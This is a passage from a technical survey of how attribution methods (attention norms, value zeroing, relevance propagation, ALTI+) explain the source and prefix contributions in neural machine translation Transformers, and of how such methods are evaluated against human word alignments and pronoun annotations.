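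Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, traced part of the problem to the formula for attention. The output of a head at position $i$ is a weighted sum of transformed vectors:

$$\mathbf{y}_i=\sum_{j}\alpha_{i,j}\,f(\mathbf{x}_j),\qquad f(\mathbf{x})=(\mathbf{x}\mathbf{W}^V+\mathbf{b}^V)\,\mathbf{W}^O$$

Here $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention weight, and $f$ turns the vector at position $j$ into a value vector and then applies the head's output matrix. A large weight on a vector close to zero passes on very little. Some invented numbers illustrate this:

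| Source position | Weight | Length of $f(\mathbf{x})$ | Length of $\alpha f(\mathbf{x})$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vertrag* | 0.08 | 2.0 | 0.16 |
| *den* | 0.02 | 1.5 | 0.03 |
| end-of-sentence marker | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.045 |

The marker has 90% of the weight, but *Vertrag* adds a vector more than three times as long. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore proposed the norm $\|\alpha f(\mathbf{x})\|$ as the score. They compare the weight alone to a gradient, because both ignore the size of the input, and they compare the norm to input times gradient.

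They first tested the idea on BERT, an encoder-only language model. Rarer words had longer transformed vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75 between length and rarity), but rarity had almost no correlation with attention weight (0.06). BERT thus reduces the influence of common words by shortening their vectors, which a chart of attention weights does not show. In a German-to-English Transformer, the end-of-sentence marker tended to have large weights and short vectors, and the norms matched human word alignments better than the weights did.

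In the same experiments, when the decoder had just received *a* and was about to write *student*, heads in the earlier layers focused on *ein* (German for *a*) and heads in the later layers on *Schüler* (*student*). When the decoder is about to write *contract*, the early layers may likewise focus on *den*, because the latest word in the prefix is *the*. Averaging attention over all layers therefore mixes the source word for the decoder's latest input with the source word for its next output.

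A vector's length does not show its direction. If one position adds (3, 0) and another adds (−3, 0), they cancel out, yet each gets a score of 3. The norm also leaves out the position's previous vector, which the residual connection adds to the output of attention. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021), by the same group, included the residual connection and the layer normalisation that rescales the sum. It calculated a mixing ratio, which compares the length of what a position received from other positions with the length of what it kept from itself. Attention rollout, an older method that multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers, had assumed that the two were equal, which gives a ratio of 0.5. In BERT-like models the measured ratio was well below that.

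### Zeroing a value vector

Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, object that the residual dominates this ratio. The vector it carries is not purely the word's own, because earlier layers have already mixed context into it. They also point out that the norms leave out the feed-forward network, which holds most of an encoder's parameters. Their alternative, value zeroing, works on one layer at a time:

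1. Run the layer as usual and record its output $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i$ at position $i$.
2. Set the value vector of position $j$ to zero in every head, but keep all queries and keys, and therefore all attention weights, as they were.
3. Compute the rest of the layer again, including the residual connections, the normalisation and the feed-forward network. This gives a new output, $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{\neg j}$.
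4. Use the cosine distance between the two outputs as the score:

$$C_{i,j}=1-\cos\bigl(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{\neg j},\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i\bigr)$$

Value zeroing leaves the attention weights on *Vertrag* unchanged, but the token no longer contributes anything through attention. Deleting the token from the layer's input would also change the queries and keys, so attention would shift among the remaining words.

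Mohebbi and colleagues evaluated value zeroing on sentences in which one cue word determines a grammatical form, such as *museums* for *these*. They multiplied the scores across the layers of BERT and compared them with the drop in probability after blanking out each word. The rank correlation was 0.26 for the original model and 0.31 for a version trained further on the task. Vector norms reached 0.19 and 0.14, and raw attention weights −0.10 and −0.07. Value zeroing correlated more strongly than the other methods, but even at 0.31, the two rankings differ widely. All the tested models were encoders.

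Nourbakhsh and colleagues applied value zeroing to encoder-decoder translation models and averaged the scores over the layers. Averaging does not trace how information from a word reaches a position. The encoder's vector at *Vertrag* also carries information about other words, so a high score for that position may partly reflect information from *Ich* or *unterschrieben*.

### Relevance propagation and its conservation rule

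Layer-wise relevance propagation traces this route backwards. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, developed it for image classifiers. It starts with the output score as the total relevance and redistributes that amount layer by layer until it reaches the input. The total must stay the same at every layer. With $R_k^{(l)}$ for the relevance of neuron $k$ in layer $l$:

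$$\sum_{k}R_k^{(l)}=f(\mathbf{x})\quad\text{for every layer }l$$

In the basic rule, a neuron $k$ divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed. If input $i$ has activation $a_i$ and a connection of weight $w_{ik}$, it receives:

$$R_{i\leftarrow k}=R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 1 and its two inputs contributed 3 and −1. The contributions sum to 2, so the inputs receive relevances of 3/2 = 1.5 and −1/2 = −0.5, which again add up to 1.

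Bach and colleagues point out that many ways of dividing relevance satisfy conservation and that some are meaningless. For example, dividing the output in proportion to absolute values would give the right total, but every input would appear to support the prediction, including those that opposed it.

Voita and colleagues adapted relevance propagation to translation because it expresses contributions as proportions. They start from the score of the model's top-ranked token and treat it as 1. As the relevance moves down through the decoder, some of it passes into the encoder at every cross-attention step and on to the source words. The rest ends up on the target prefix, so the source and prefix shares add up to 1. In an English-to-French model, the source share fell as the translation grew longer, and it fell sharply for the end-of-sentence token.

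Their version counts only positive contributions, so the two inputs in the example would receive 1 and 0. Voita and colleagues had also tried giving positive and negative contributions equal importance, but they did not find the resulting heatmaps reasonable. Judging heatmaps by whether they look reasonable tests what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility, and doesn't show which version is more faithful to the model.

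Attention is also difficult to handle because it multiplies the attention weights by the values, and both depend on the input. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali et al., 2022) treats the attention weights and the scaling factor in layer normalisation as constants, which makes both steps linear, so the basic rule applies. In attention, all the relevance then goes to the values, and none goes to the queries and keys that produced the weights. A later variant, AttnLRP, splits the relevance equally between the weights and the values.

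*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that equal splitting can depend on the order of multiplication. For example, $x_1x_2x_3$ with the values 2, 3 and 4 has an output of 24. A network that computes $x_1x_2$ first gives 12 to $x_3$ and 6 to each of the other inputs, while a network that computes $x_2x_3$ first gives 12 to $x_1$ and 6 to each of the others. Both networks compute the same function, so integrated gradients would give them identical scores, and setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24 in both. The paper also reports that, in BERT sentiment classifiers, the version with constant attention weights agreed better with the effects of leaving words out than AttnLRP did.

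In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) more directly criticize the method that Voita and colleagues used, arguing that it does not conserve relevance inside the attention layers. If so, its source and prefix shares need caution, because conservation was the reason for reading them as proportions. Rescaling can make the shares sum to 1 again, but it cannot recover how much relevance each token should have received.

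### ALTI+: writing a block as a sum

ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions) works forwards from the input. It measures how much each position contributes to each layer's output, then combines these contributions across layers. Ferrando and colleagues extended it from encoder-only models to translation models as ALTI+.

Take self-attention in an encoder layer. Let $\mathbf{M}_h$ be the single matrix that does the work of head $h$'s value matrix and output matrix in one step. Position $j$ then sends position $i$ the vector

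$$F_i(\mathbf{x}_j)=\Bigl(\sum_{h}\alpha_{i,j}^{h}\,\mathbf{M}_h\Bigr)\mathbf{x}_j$$

This is the weighted, transformed vector from the norm-based method, summed over the heads. The block adds up these vectors, a bias $\mathbf{b}_O$ and the residual $\mathbf{x}_i$, and then applies layer normalisation:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i=\text{LN}\Bigl(\sum_{j=1}^{J}F_i(\mathbf{x}_j)+\mathbf{b}_O+\mathbf{x}_i\Bigr)$$

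Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies by a learned scale $\boldsymbol{\gamma}$ and adds a learned bias $\boldsymbol{\beta}$. Only the division stands in the way of splitting up the sum, because $\sigma$ depends on all the terms together. After the run, however, $\sigma$ is a known number. With that number held fixed, the other operations apply to each term separately:

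$$\text{LN}\Bigl(\sum_j\mathbf{u}_j\Bigr)=\sum_j L(\mathbf{u}_j)+\boldsymbol{\beta},\qquad L(\mathbf{u})=\boldsymbol{\gamma}\odot\frac{\mathbf{u}-\mu(\mathbf{u})}{\sigma}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\mu$ is the mean. The block's output is now one transformed vector per position, plus a constant $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ that collects the biases:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i=\sum_{j=1}^{J}T_i(\mathbf{x}_j)+\boldsymbol{\epsilon},\qquad T_i(\mathbf{x}_j)=\begin{cases}L(F_i(\mathbf{x}_j)) & j\neq i\\ L(F_i(\mathbf{x}_j)+\mathbf{x}_i) & j=i\end{cases}$$

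The residual belongs to position $i$ itself. The decomposition is exact up to this point, because the terms for this one run add up to the output.

The next step turns vectors into scores, and here the method involves a choice. Ferrando and colleagues measure how far each transformed vector is from the output by Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between entries. The closer the vector, the larger the contribution:

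$$d_{i,j}=\|\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i-T_i(\mathbf{x}_j)\|_1,\qquad c_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{\max(0,\;\|\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i\|_1-d_{i,j})}{\sum_{k}\max(0,\;\|\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i\|_1-d_{i,k})}$$

Suppose three positions contribute (3, 1), (2, 2) and (−1, −1), with no biases. The output is (4, 2), and its entries add up to 6. The distances are 2, 2 and 8, so the numerators are 4, 4 and 0, and the contributions are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Vector norms would give the third position about 19% of the total length even though its vector opposes the output, while ALTI gives it 0. Because ALTI contributions can't be negative, a position that opposes the output can get the same score as one that contributes a zero vector.

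### From one block to the whole model

The contributions in one encoder layer form a matrix $\mathbf{C}$, with a row for each output position and a column for each input position. Each row adds up to one. Multiplying the matrices of all $L$ layers adds up every path from a source word to an encoder output, and the strength of a path is the product of the contributions along it:

$$\mathbf{C}^{\text{enc}}=\mathbf{C}^{L}\cdot\mathbf{C}^{L-1}\cdots\mathbf{C}^{1}$$

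ALTI takes this multiplication from attention rollout but uses contributions in place of attention weights. In a German-to-English model with six encoder layers, 41% of the contribution to a final encoder vector came from the word at the same position. In M2M, a translation model for 100 languages with twelve encoder layers, the share was above 47%. By this measure, more than half of the encoder vector that cross-attention receives at a word's position comes from other words.

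A decoder layer has two attention blocks. Self-attention works as before and gives the share of each prefix token in its output, $\tilde{\mathbf{y}}_t^{s}$. Cross-attention then combines this vector with the encoder outputs $\mathbf{e}_j$:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{y}}_t=\text{LN}\Bigl(\sum_{j=1}^{J}F_t^{c}(\mathbf{e}_j)+\mathbf{b}_O+\tilde{\mathbf{y}}_t^{s}\Bigr)$$

Everything from the prefix enters through the residual $\tilde{\mathbf{y}}_t^{s}$. ALTI+ splits the sum and measures distances to compute a share for each encoder position and one for the residual. It then divides the residual's share among the prefix tokens in proportion to their self-attention contributions. If the residual's share is 0.6 and two prefix tokens contribute 25% and 75% of the self-attention output, their shares are 0.15 and 0.45.

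The shares of the encoder positions need converting into shares of the source words, so the method multiplies them by the encoder matrix. For decoder layer $l$:

$$\mathbf{C}^{*l}_{\tilde{y}_t\leftarrow\mathbf{x}}=\mathbf{C}^{l}_{\tilde{y}_t\leftarrow\mathbf{e}}\cdot\mathbf{C}^{\text{enc}}$$

In the first decoder layer, this is already the source contribution, $\mathbf{R}^1=\mathbf{C}^{*1}$. In every later layer, information from the source arrives by two routes. Some comes directly through the layer's own cross-attention, and some is already in the vectors at the prefix positions because lower layers put it there. The recursion adds the two:

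$$\mathbf{R}^{l}_{\tilde{y}_t\leftarrow\mathbf{x}}=\mathbf{C}^{l}_{\tilde{y}_t\leftarrow\mathbf{y}_{<t}}\cdot\mathbf{R}^{l-1}_{\tilde{\mathbf{y}}\leftarrow\mathbf{x}}+\mathbf{C}^{*l}_{\tilde{y}_t\leftarrow\mathbf{x}}$$

$\mathbf{R}^{l-1}$ has one row for each position in the prefix. The contributions of the prefix tokens themselves have only one route, from layer to layer within the decoder:

$$\mathbf{R}_{\tilde{y}_t\leftarrow\mathbf{y}_{<t}}=\mathbf{C}^{L}_{\tilde{\mathbf{y}}\leftarrow\mathbf{y}_{<t}}\cdots\mathbf{C}^{1}_{\tilde{\mathbf{y}}\leftarrow\mathbf{y}_{<t}}$$

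### A two-layer example

The headline *Vertrag unterschrieben* means *Contract signed*. Suppose a model with two decoder layers is about to write *Contract*. There are two source tokens if one leaves out the end-of-sentence marker. The decoder has produced no words yet, but it receives a marker that starts the translation, and ALTI+ counts this marker as one prefix token. The invented encoder matrix is:

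$$\mathbf{C}^{\text{enc}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.3&0.7\end{pmatrix}$$

The first row means that the encoder vector at *Vertrag* is 80% *Vertrag* and 20% *unterschrieben*. The decoder layers have these contributions:

| Decoder layer | Position of *Vertrag* | Position of *unterschrieben* | Prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

First, convert positions into words:

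$$\mathbf{C}^{*1}=(0.5,\;0.1)\,\mathbf{C}^{\text{enc}}=(0.40+0.03,\;0.10+0.07)=(0.43,\;0.17)$$

$$\mathbf{C}^{*2}=(0.2,\;0.3)\,\mathbf{C}^{\text{enc}}=(0.16+0.09,\;0.04+0.21)=(0.25,\;0.25)$$

After layer 1, the source contributions are (0.43, 0.17). Layer 2 takes half of its output from the prefix position, which passes on half of those contributions, and adds its own:

$$\mathbf{R}^{2}=0.5\,(0.43,\;0.17)+(0.25,\;0.25)=(0.465,\;0.335)$$

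The start marker keeps 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The final scores are 0.465 for *Vertrag*, 0.335 for *unterschrieben* and 0.20 for the prefix, and they add up to one.

If we looked only at layer 2, we would attribute half the prediction to the prefix. But after layer 1, the vector at the prefix position was already 60% source information, so 0.3 of that 0.5 comes from the two German words. We would miss this contribution if we analyzed only the last layer's cross-attention.

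With real sentences, the prefix scores often show links between English words. When M2M translated a Spanish sentence, *for* depended on *thanks*, *Williams* on *Mr.*, and *into* on *introducing*. M2M also receives a tag that names the language, and this tag contributed almost evenly to every output word except proper nouns and borrowed English words such as *hobby*. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that these words look alike across languages, so the model does not need the tag for them.

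### Skipping the source

The weights of a cross-attention head must add up to one, even when no source word helps with the next token. In *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) found that in such cases their German-to-English model often put the weight on the end-of-sentence marker or the final full stop, and that one of these tokens had a value vector close to zero. Cross-attention then adds almost nothing to the residual, so the decoder continues with what it had from the prefix. The token with the near-zero vector varied across five training runs from different random starting points, and in one run it was the full stop.

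The kinds of words involved fit this explanation. The table gives the share of output tokens for which the marker and the full stop received more than half of the attention:

| Part of speech | Share |
|---|---|
| Prepositions and postpositions | 49.1% |
| Particles | 33.9% |
| Subordinating conjunctions | 30.7% |
| Nouns | 24.0% |
| Determiners | 9.4% |
| Numerals | 6.8% |

A model can often predict a preposition from the English words before it, such as *for* after *thanking*, but it has to get a number from the source. Ferrando and Costa-jussà also added random noise to the source embeddings and to the prefix embeddings separately, and measured how much the output probability varied. For *gentlemen* in *ladies and gentlemen*, noise in the prefix had a large effect, as expected for a set phrase. A chart of raw attention weights would link *gentlemen* to the end of the German sentence. This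 link reflects how little the source contributed at that step, although it looks like a mistake.

ALTI+ also supports the finding. In almost every layer, the residual's contribution was strongly and positively correlated with the attention the end-of-sentence marker received. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because when the marker's value vector is near zero, shifting attention to it almost automatically increases the residual's share. The correlation confirms that the skip happens inside the block, but the noise test is better evidence of how the skip affects the output.

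Using relevance propagation, Voita and colleagues found that the end-of-sentence token contributed more than any other source token in their English-to-French model. They suggest that it may help the model keep track of the distance to the end of the sentence. ALTI+, by contrast, gives the same token almost no contribution to cross-attention in the German-to-English model. The models differ, but so do the methods. Voita and colleagues pass relevance through the softmax that produces the attention weights, whereas ALTI+ treats the weights as given. The token's measured contribution may therefore depend on whether the method counts drawing attention away from other words as a contribution.

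### Attention sinks in NLLB-200

Researchers who study language models call tokens that absorb large amounts of attention without being relevant attention sinks. Mutisya and Mugane (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, measured them in the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages. They translated 1,000 English sentences into four African languages and added up the cross-attention over all layers, heads and steps:

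| Translation into | Special tokens, mostly the end-of-sentence marker | Language tags | Punctuation | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 78.1% | 2.0% | 3.4% | 16.5% |
| Kikuyu | 86.6% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 9.4% |
| Somali | 82.3% | 1.7% | 2.7% | 13.3% |
| Luo | 85.7% | 2.0% | 3.1% | 9.2% |

Tokens without content thus took between 83% and 91% of the attention. For German, Turkish, Chinese and Hindi the figure was 80% to 83%.

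Their correction sets the weights of these tokens to zero and rescales the rest to add up to one. With $\mathbf{a}$ for the attention weights and $\mathbf{m}$ for a list that has a 1 for each content token and a 0 for every other token:

$$\mathbf{a}^{*}=\frac{\mathbf{a}\odot\mathbf{m}}{\sum_i a_i m_i}$$

The correction raised the reported similarity from 36.7% to 70.7%. This is the cosine similarity between a sentence's average attention and a uniform distribution, so it measures how evenly attention spreads over the source tokens. Removing the token with most of the weight usually makes the rest look more even. The increase shows how strongly the sinks distort such statistics, but it doesn't show that the corrected weights explain the translation better.

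The correction also discards information about how much the source contributed. Suppose that at one step the end-of-sentence marker has a weight of 0.95, *Vertrag* 0.04 and *den* 0.01, and that at another step the weights are 0.10, 0.72 and 0.18. After the correction, both steps show 0.80 for *Vertrag* and 0.20 for *den*. If the marker's value vector is near zero, as in the German-to-English models, the model mostly skipped the source at the first step but not at the second. The corrected chart may still help someone look for word correspondences.

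The paper's further conclusions about individual languages need caution because some of its figures conflict. Elsewhere in the text, content tokens hold 30–35% of the original attention and language tags 40–45%, but neither range matches the table. The reported entropies, which measure how widely attention is spread, are 6.5 to 6.9 bits, but the maximum for an average source sentence of about 22 tokens is about 4.5 bits. The central finding about the end-of-sentence marker is more secure because it agrees with the earlier work on other translation models.

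### What ALTI+ leaves out

ALTI+ traces contributions only as far as the decoder's last vector, leaving out the final matrix and softmax. The probabilities of *contract* and *treaty* come from the same vector, so ALTI+ gives both words the same scores. A contrastive deletion score can show that *Vertrag* supports both words while *Ich* favours *contract*, but ALTI+ cannot. Its scores are also shares of a total, so a score of 0.465 for *Vertrag* does not mean that the probability would fall by 46.5% without it.

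ALTI+ also leaves out the feed-forward networks. These networks process each position separately, so they cannot bring in information from other words directly, but they can amplify or erase information that attention has already brought in. If layer 1 mixes *unterschrieben* into a vector and the feed-forward network then removes most of it, ALTI+ still passes the full share on to layer 2. Value zeroing includes the feed-forward network within each layer. In the comparison by Mohebbi and colleagues on BERT, value zeroing had correlations of 0.26 and 0.31 with the effects of blanking out words, compared with 0.17 and 0.19 for the original ALTI. The two methods differ in other ways, so the gap may not be due to the feed-forward networks alone.

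A successor, ALTI-Logit, addresses the first of these gaps. Arras and colleagues describe how it decomposes a particular token's score before the softmax, and they use it to explain the difference between the scores of two verb forms. ALTI-Logit exists for decoder-only language models, so the same calculation could compare *contract* with *treaty* in such a model prompted to translate. The sum now includes the feed-forward networks' contributions, but as separate amounts that the method does not trace back to words. If *contract* scores 5 points higher than *treaty* and the feed-forward networks contribute 3 of those points, ALTI-Logit can divide only the other 2 among the input tokens.

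## Comparing attributions with human judgement

Different attribution methods can give the words in the same sentence very different scores, so many researchers have compared the scores with human annotations. Some annotations are word alignments, which link each target word to the source words it translates, and others mark the context words a translator needed to choose a pronoun. Agreement with these annotations measures plausibility, but whether it also indicates faithfulness depends on the model and the kind of word.

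### Alignment error rate

Annotators cannot always decide on a single link. In *Ich habe den Vertrag gestern unterschrieben*, the auxiliary *habe* helps to form the past tense, which English expresses within *signed*. Annotators therefore mark some links as sure and others as merely possible. Let $S$ be the set of sure links, $P$ the set of all acceptable links (including the sure ones) and $A$ the set of predicted links. Alignment error rate, or AER, is then:

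$$\text{AER}=1-\frac{|A\cap S|+|A\cap P|}{|A|+|S|}$$

To get predicted links from an attribution, researchers usually link each target token to the source token with the highest score.

Suppose the annotators mark five sure links, *Ich–I*, *unterschrieben–signed*, *den–the*, *Vertrag–contract* and *gestern–yesterday*, and one possible link, *habe–signed*. An attribution method gets *I*, *the* and *contract* right, links *signed* to *habe*, and wrongly links *yesterday* to *unterschrieben*. Three of its five links are sure and four are acceptable:

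$$\text{AER}=1-\frac{3+4}{5+5}=0.30$$

Papers usually report this as 30. Linking *signed* to *unterschrieben* would have given 20, and linking it to *Vertrag* 40, so a possible link adds half as much error as a wrong one.

AER depends only on which source token ranks highest, so a method that gives *Vertrag* 90% of the total score gets the same AER as one that scores it barely above the other words. Scores for prefix tokens do not affect AER.

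### Results for German to English

In three studies with almost the same set-up, researchers trained Transformers on about 1.9 million German-English sentence pairs from the European Parliament and tested the attributions on 508 pairs that people had aligned. The annotators had aligned human translations, so the researchers fed those translations to the model as prefixes and scored their words, even those the model would not have chosen.

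| Study | Score | Part of the model | Target word compared | AER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Attention weights | last layer | next output | 53.4 |
| | Input times gradient | whole model | next output | 77.7 |
| | The same with SmoothGrad | whole model | next output | 36.4 |
| Kobayashi and colleagues | Attention weights | layer 4 or 5 | next output | 47.7 |
| | Vector norms | layer 5 | next output | 41.4 |
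| | Attention weights | layer 2 | latest input | 29.8 |
| | Vector norms | layer 2 | latest input | 25.0 |
| Ferrando and colleagues | ALTI+ contributions | layer 5 | next output | 38.8 |

In the first study, input times gradient did much worse than attention until the researchers applied SmoothGrad, using 30 noisy copies of each sentence. The same smoothing made attention weights slightly worse (55.8).

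Ding and colleagues also argued that the sign of a score matters. In one example from a convolutional model, the German word *nur* ("only") had a high unsigned score for the English word *should*, although the reference translation left *nur* out. The signed score was strongly negative, meaning that *nur* made *should* less likely. An annotator would not link the two words, so the high unsigned score counts as an error even though *nur* may have influenced the model's prediction. But for the German-to-English Transformer, the signed and unsigned versions both scored 36.4 after smoothing.

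Ferrando and colleagues compare their AER of 38.8 with 47.7 for attention weights and 41.4 for vector norms. The last two figures match those from Kobayashi and colleagues exactly, including the standard deviations, so they should not count as a second measurement. Extending the norms to cover the residual connection and layer normalisation gave an AER of 42.5, no better than the simpler norms. ALTI+ splits the block in the same way, so its distance-based scoring probably explains its lower AER. The 38.8 applies only to the contributions of encoder positions within one cross-attention block, not to the final ALTI+ scores for source words.

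GIZA++, an alignment tool from the era of statistical translation, scores 21.0 on the same data. It learns word correspondences from a corpus of translated sentences, without using the neural model. AER therefore doesn't measure faithfulness. If it did, GIZA++ would be the best available explanation of all these Transformers, even though it would produce the same links for a model that ignored the German sentence completely.

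### Why the figures do not form a ranking

The studies' numbers are not directly comparable, even though the data are shared, because the studies differ in which target word they pair with the model's weights. When the decoder has just received *the* and is about to write *contract*, a study can compare the top-weighted German word with the annotators' link for *contract*, the next output, or for *the*, the latest input. This choice also changes which layer scores best, since early layers tend to match the input and later layers the output. For attention weights, the best AER is 47.7 for the next output and 29.8 for the latest input.

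Ferrando and Costa-jussà used the next output word in their analysis, although using the decoder's input word gives a lower error. In their view, comparing with the input word shows how well the model matches a word it already has, but reveals less about how the source influences the next prediction. If the model has just written *the* and next writes *contract*, an accurate link for *the* does little to explain why it chose *contract*.

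The AER also depends on the layer. For vector norms compared with the next output, the mean AER over all layers is 62.9, against 41.4 for the best layer. Researchers identified the best layer using the human alignments, which they would not have for a new language pair. Kobayashi and colleagues tried selecting the layer with the largest norms instead. This found the best layer for the latest input, with an AER of 25.0, but led to an AER of 83.0 for the next output.

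Results from different language pairs are even harder to compare, since the training data and test sentences change. With SmoothGrad, Ding and colleagues got an AER of 36.4 for German to English (1.9 million training pairs), 29.7 for English to French (1.1 million) and 41.2 for Romanian to English (0.4 million). GIZA++ scored 21.0, 8.0 and 28.7 on the same language pairs, so some of the variation comes from the difficulty of the alignment task. They also combined the links from their German-to-English and English-to-German models, which reduced AER to 29.0. But the two models were trained separately, so the combined alignment does not explain either of them.

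### Alignment errors that describe the model correctly

Ferrando and Costa-jussà examined the kinds of errors found in attention weights. When they compared the weights with the next output, 60.6% of the errors belonged to classes in which attention went to the end-of-sentence marker or the final punctuation mark. These classes included words with no direct translation and the last pieces of split words. When they compared the weights with the decoder's latest input, the share was 38.7%.

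As the previous section described, attention to these tokens lets the decoder skip the source and continue from the prefix. In *thanking Mr Burtone for his report*, the model took the first of the three pieces of *Burtone* almost entirely from the source, but the later pieces also drew on those already written. Gradients showed that *thanking* strongly influenced *for*. A faithful explanation of *for* should therefore give *thanking* a high score, but this would not improve the AER, which counts only links to German words.

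Setting the attention weights of the final tokens to zero lowered AER from 47.7 to 39.3. Giving more weight to heads with larger gradients lowered it further, to 38.5. Zeroing the weights, like the similar correction for NLLB-200, hides cases where the model relied on the prefix, so a method can improve its AER by discarding accurate information about the model.

The evidence from Ferrando and Costa-jussà supports the claim that attention to the final tokens indicates how much the source as a whole contributes to a predicted word. The paper's title makes a broader claim, that attention weights "largely explain" the model's predictions. The noise test changed all the source embeddings at once, so it cannot show whether the German word with the highest remaining weight mattered more than the others.

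### The case for alignment as a check

There is still a reasonable case for using alignment to evaluate attribution. Ferrando considered it well suited because both concern how important source words are to a target word. Suppose a model reliably writes *contract* for *Vertrag* and *letter* for *Brief* in otherwise identical sentences. Information about the noun must then be reaching the output, so a method that gives *gestern* the highest score for *contract* is probably wrong about the model. The argument is strongest for names and numbers, which can rarely be predicted from the prefix.

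This makes AER useful for catching large failures. The same Transformer had an AER of 77.7 with input times gradient and 36.4 after smoothing. It could hardly translate competently if its predictions depended on the words that the unsmoothed scores picked out. Ding and colleagues also found a lower AER, 26.6 with SmoothGrad, when the model produced its own translation. They suggest that the model is more confident in its own words and translates more literally than people do. This result supports the defence only weakly, because the reference alignments for those translations came from an automatic aligner rather than from people.

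Small differences in AER are much weaker evidence. The 2.6-point gap between ALTI+ and vector norms could come from articles and prepositions, where an annotator's link may have little to do with what the model used. Even for nouns, a source word can influence the model's choice without being a translation of the output word. If *Ich* led the model to choose *contract* over *treaty*, a contrastive attribution should highlight *Ich*, but AER would count that as an error. Ding and colleagues could not tell whether errors came from the model, the attribution method or ambiguity in the alignments. They suggested that researchers may want to benchmark saliency on simpler tasks, such as subject-verb agreement, instead of alignment.

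Grammatical labels are another possible standard. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and Schommer (2025), in *Quantifying the Overlap*, linked source and target tokens that had the same part of speech according to the software library spaCy. Saliency agreed more than value zeroing did with these links and with similar ones for grammatical roles. However, saliency was less useful when the researchers gave each method's scores to new translation models during training and testing. For French to English, value zeroing raised BLEU from 28.8 to 40.0, while saliency raised it to 30.0. The scores came from sentence pairs that included the correct translation, so the gain may partly reflect leaked answers.

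### Which words settle a pronoun

Some translation choices depend on an earlier sentence. In the French translation of *Have we got her report? Yes, it's in the infirmary already*, *it* must become the masculine pronoun *il* because *rapport* ("report") is masculine. An alignment links *il* to *it* but does not explain why the translator chose *il* over *elle*.

Yin, Fernandes and colleagues (2021), in *Do Context-Aware Translation Models Pay the Right Attention?*, asked 20 professional translators which words they used to choose between French pronouns. The translators saw an English sentence, two French versions with different pronouns, and varying amounts of context. They chose a version and highlighted the words that helped them most. The resulting dataset, SCAT, contains about 14,000 annotated examples.

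Without context, the translators chose correctly 78.4% of the time. One earlier English sentence raised this to 90.6%, one earlier French sentence to 93.0%, and five sentences in each language to 95.9%. They highlighted the noun that the pronoun referred to about three times as often in French as in English, presumably because the French noun shows its gender.

Pairs of translators chose the same pronoun 91% of the time, but the overlap between the words they highlighted as reasons had an average F1 of 0.52. F1 combines precision and recall and equals 1 for identical selections. Translators agreed less on the words partly because the instructions told them to mark only the most salient ones when several were each sufficient. An attribution can therefore score lower for choosing a different word that would also have been enough to determine the pronoun.

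The researchers then trained a Transformer on film subtitles, with the five previous sentences in each language as context, and compared its attention with the highlighted words in 1,000 examples. The table shows the best result for any layer and head:

| Type of attention | Share of attention on highlighted words | Tokens to check before finding a highlighted one |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder self-attention | 0.61 | 8.5 |
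| Cross-attention | 0.13 | 11.3 |
| Decoder self-attention | 0.10 | 13.5 |
| Equal attention to every token | 0.04 | 12.6 |

The second column of figures comes from checking tokens in order of attention, starting with the highest. By this measure, even the best decoder self-attention head did worse than giving every token equal attention.

This could mean that attention is a poor explanation, or that the model did not rely on the same words as people. To find out, Yin and colleagues masked parts of the context and measured how often the model gave the correct French version a higher probability than the incorrect one. The model scored 82.5% with the full context, 75.1% without the words the translators had highlighted, 76.0% with random context words masked instead, and 65.3% with all the context masked. The model did use context, but it hardly depended more on the highlighted words than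 on others, so a faithful attribution for it should often differ from the translators' highlights.

Another version of the model was trained with a penalty for attention that differed from the human highlights. When training started from an already trained translation model, accuracy rose to 86.7%. Masking the highlighted words lowered it to 55.0%, while random masking lowered it only to 80.4%. The share of cross-attention on highlighted words rose from 0.13 to 0.63. This model's attention agreed with the human highlights, and its predictions did depend on the highlighted words. However, only the masking test established that dependence, and the attention agreed because the penalty had trained it to.

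### Finding the context-sensitive words first

SCAT covers only pronouns that the researchers selected in advance. Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, developed a method called PECoRe that first finds which output words depended on context, and then which context words they depended on:

1. The model translates a sentence with its context.
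2. The method computes the probabilities for each output token again without the context, but with the same current sentence and prefix. It selects the tokens for which the two sets of probabilities differ unusually strongly.
3. For each selected token, it computes the gradient of that difference with respect to the context tokens, and picks the ones with unusually high scores.

One measure of the difference in the second step is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which covers the whole vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$:

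$$D_{\text{KL}}=\sum_{v\in\mathcal{V}}P_{\text{ctx}}(v)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{ctx}}(v)}{P_{\text{no-ctx}}(v)}$$

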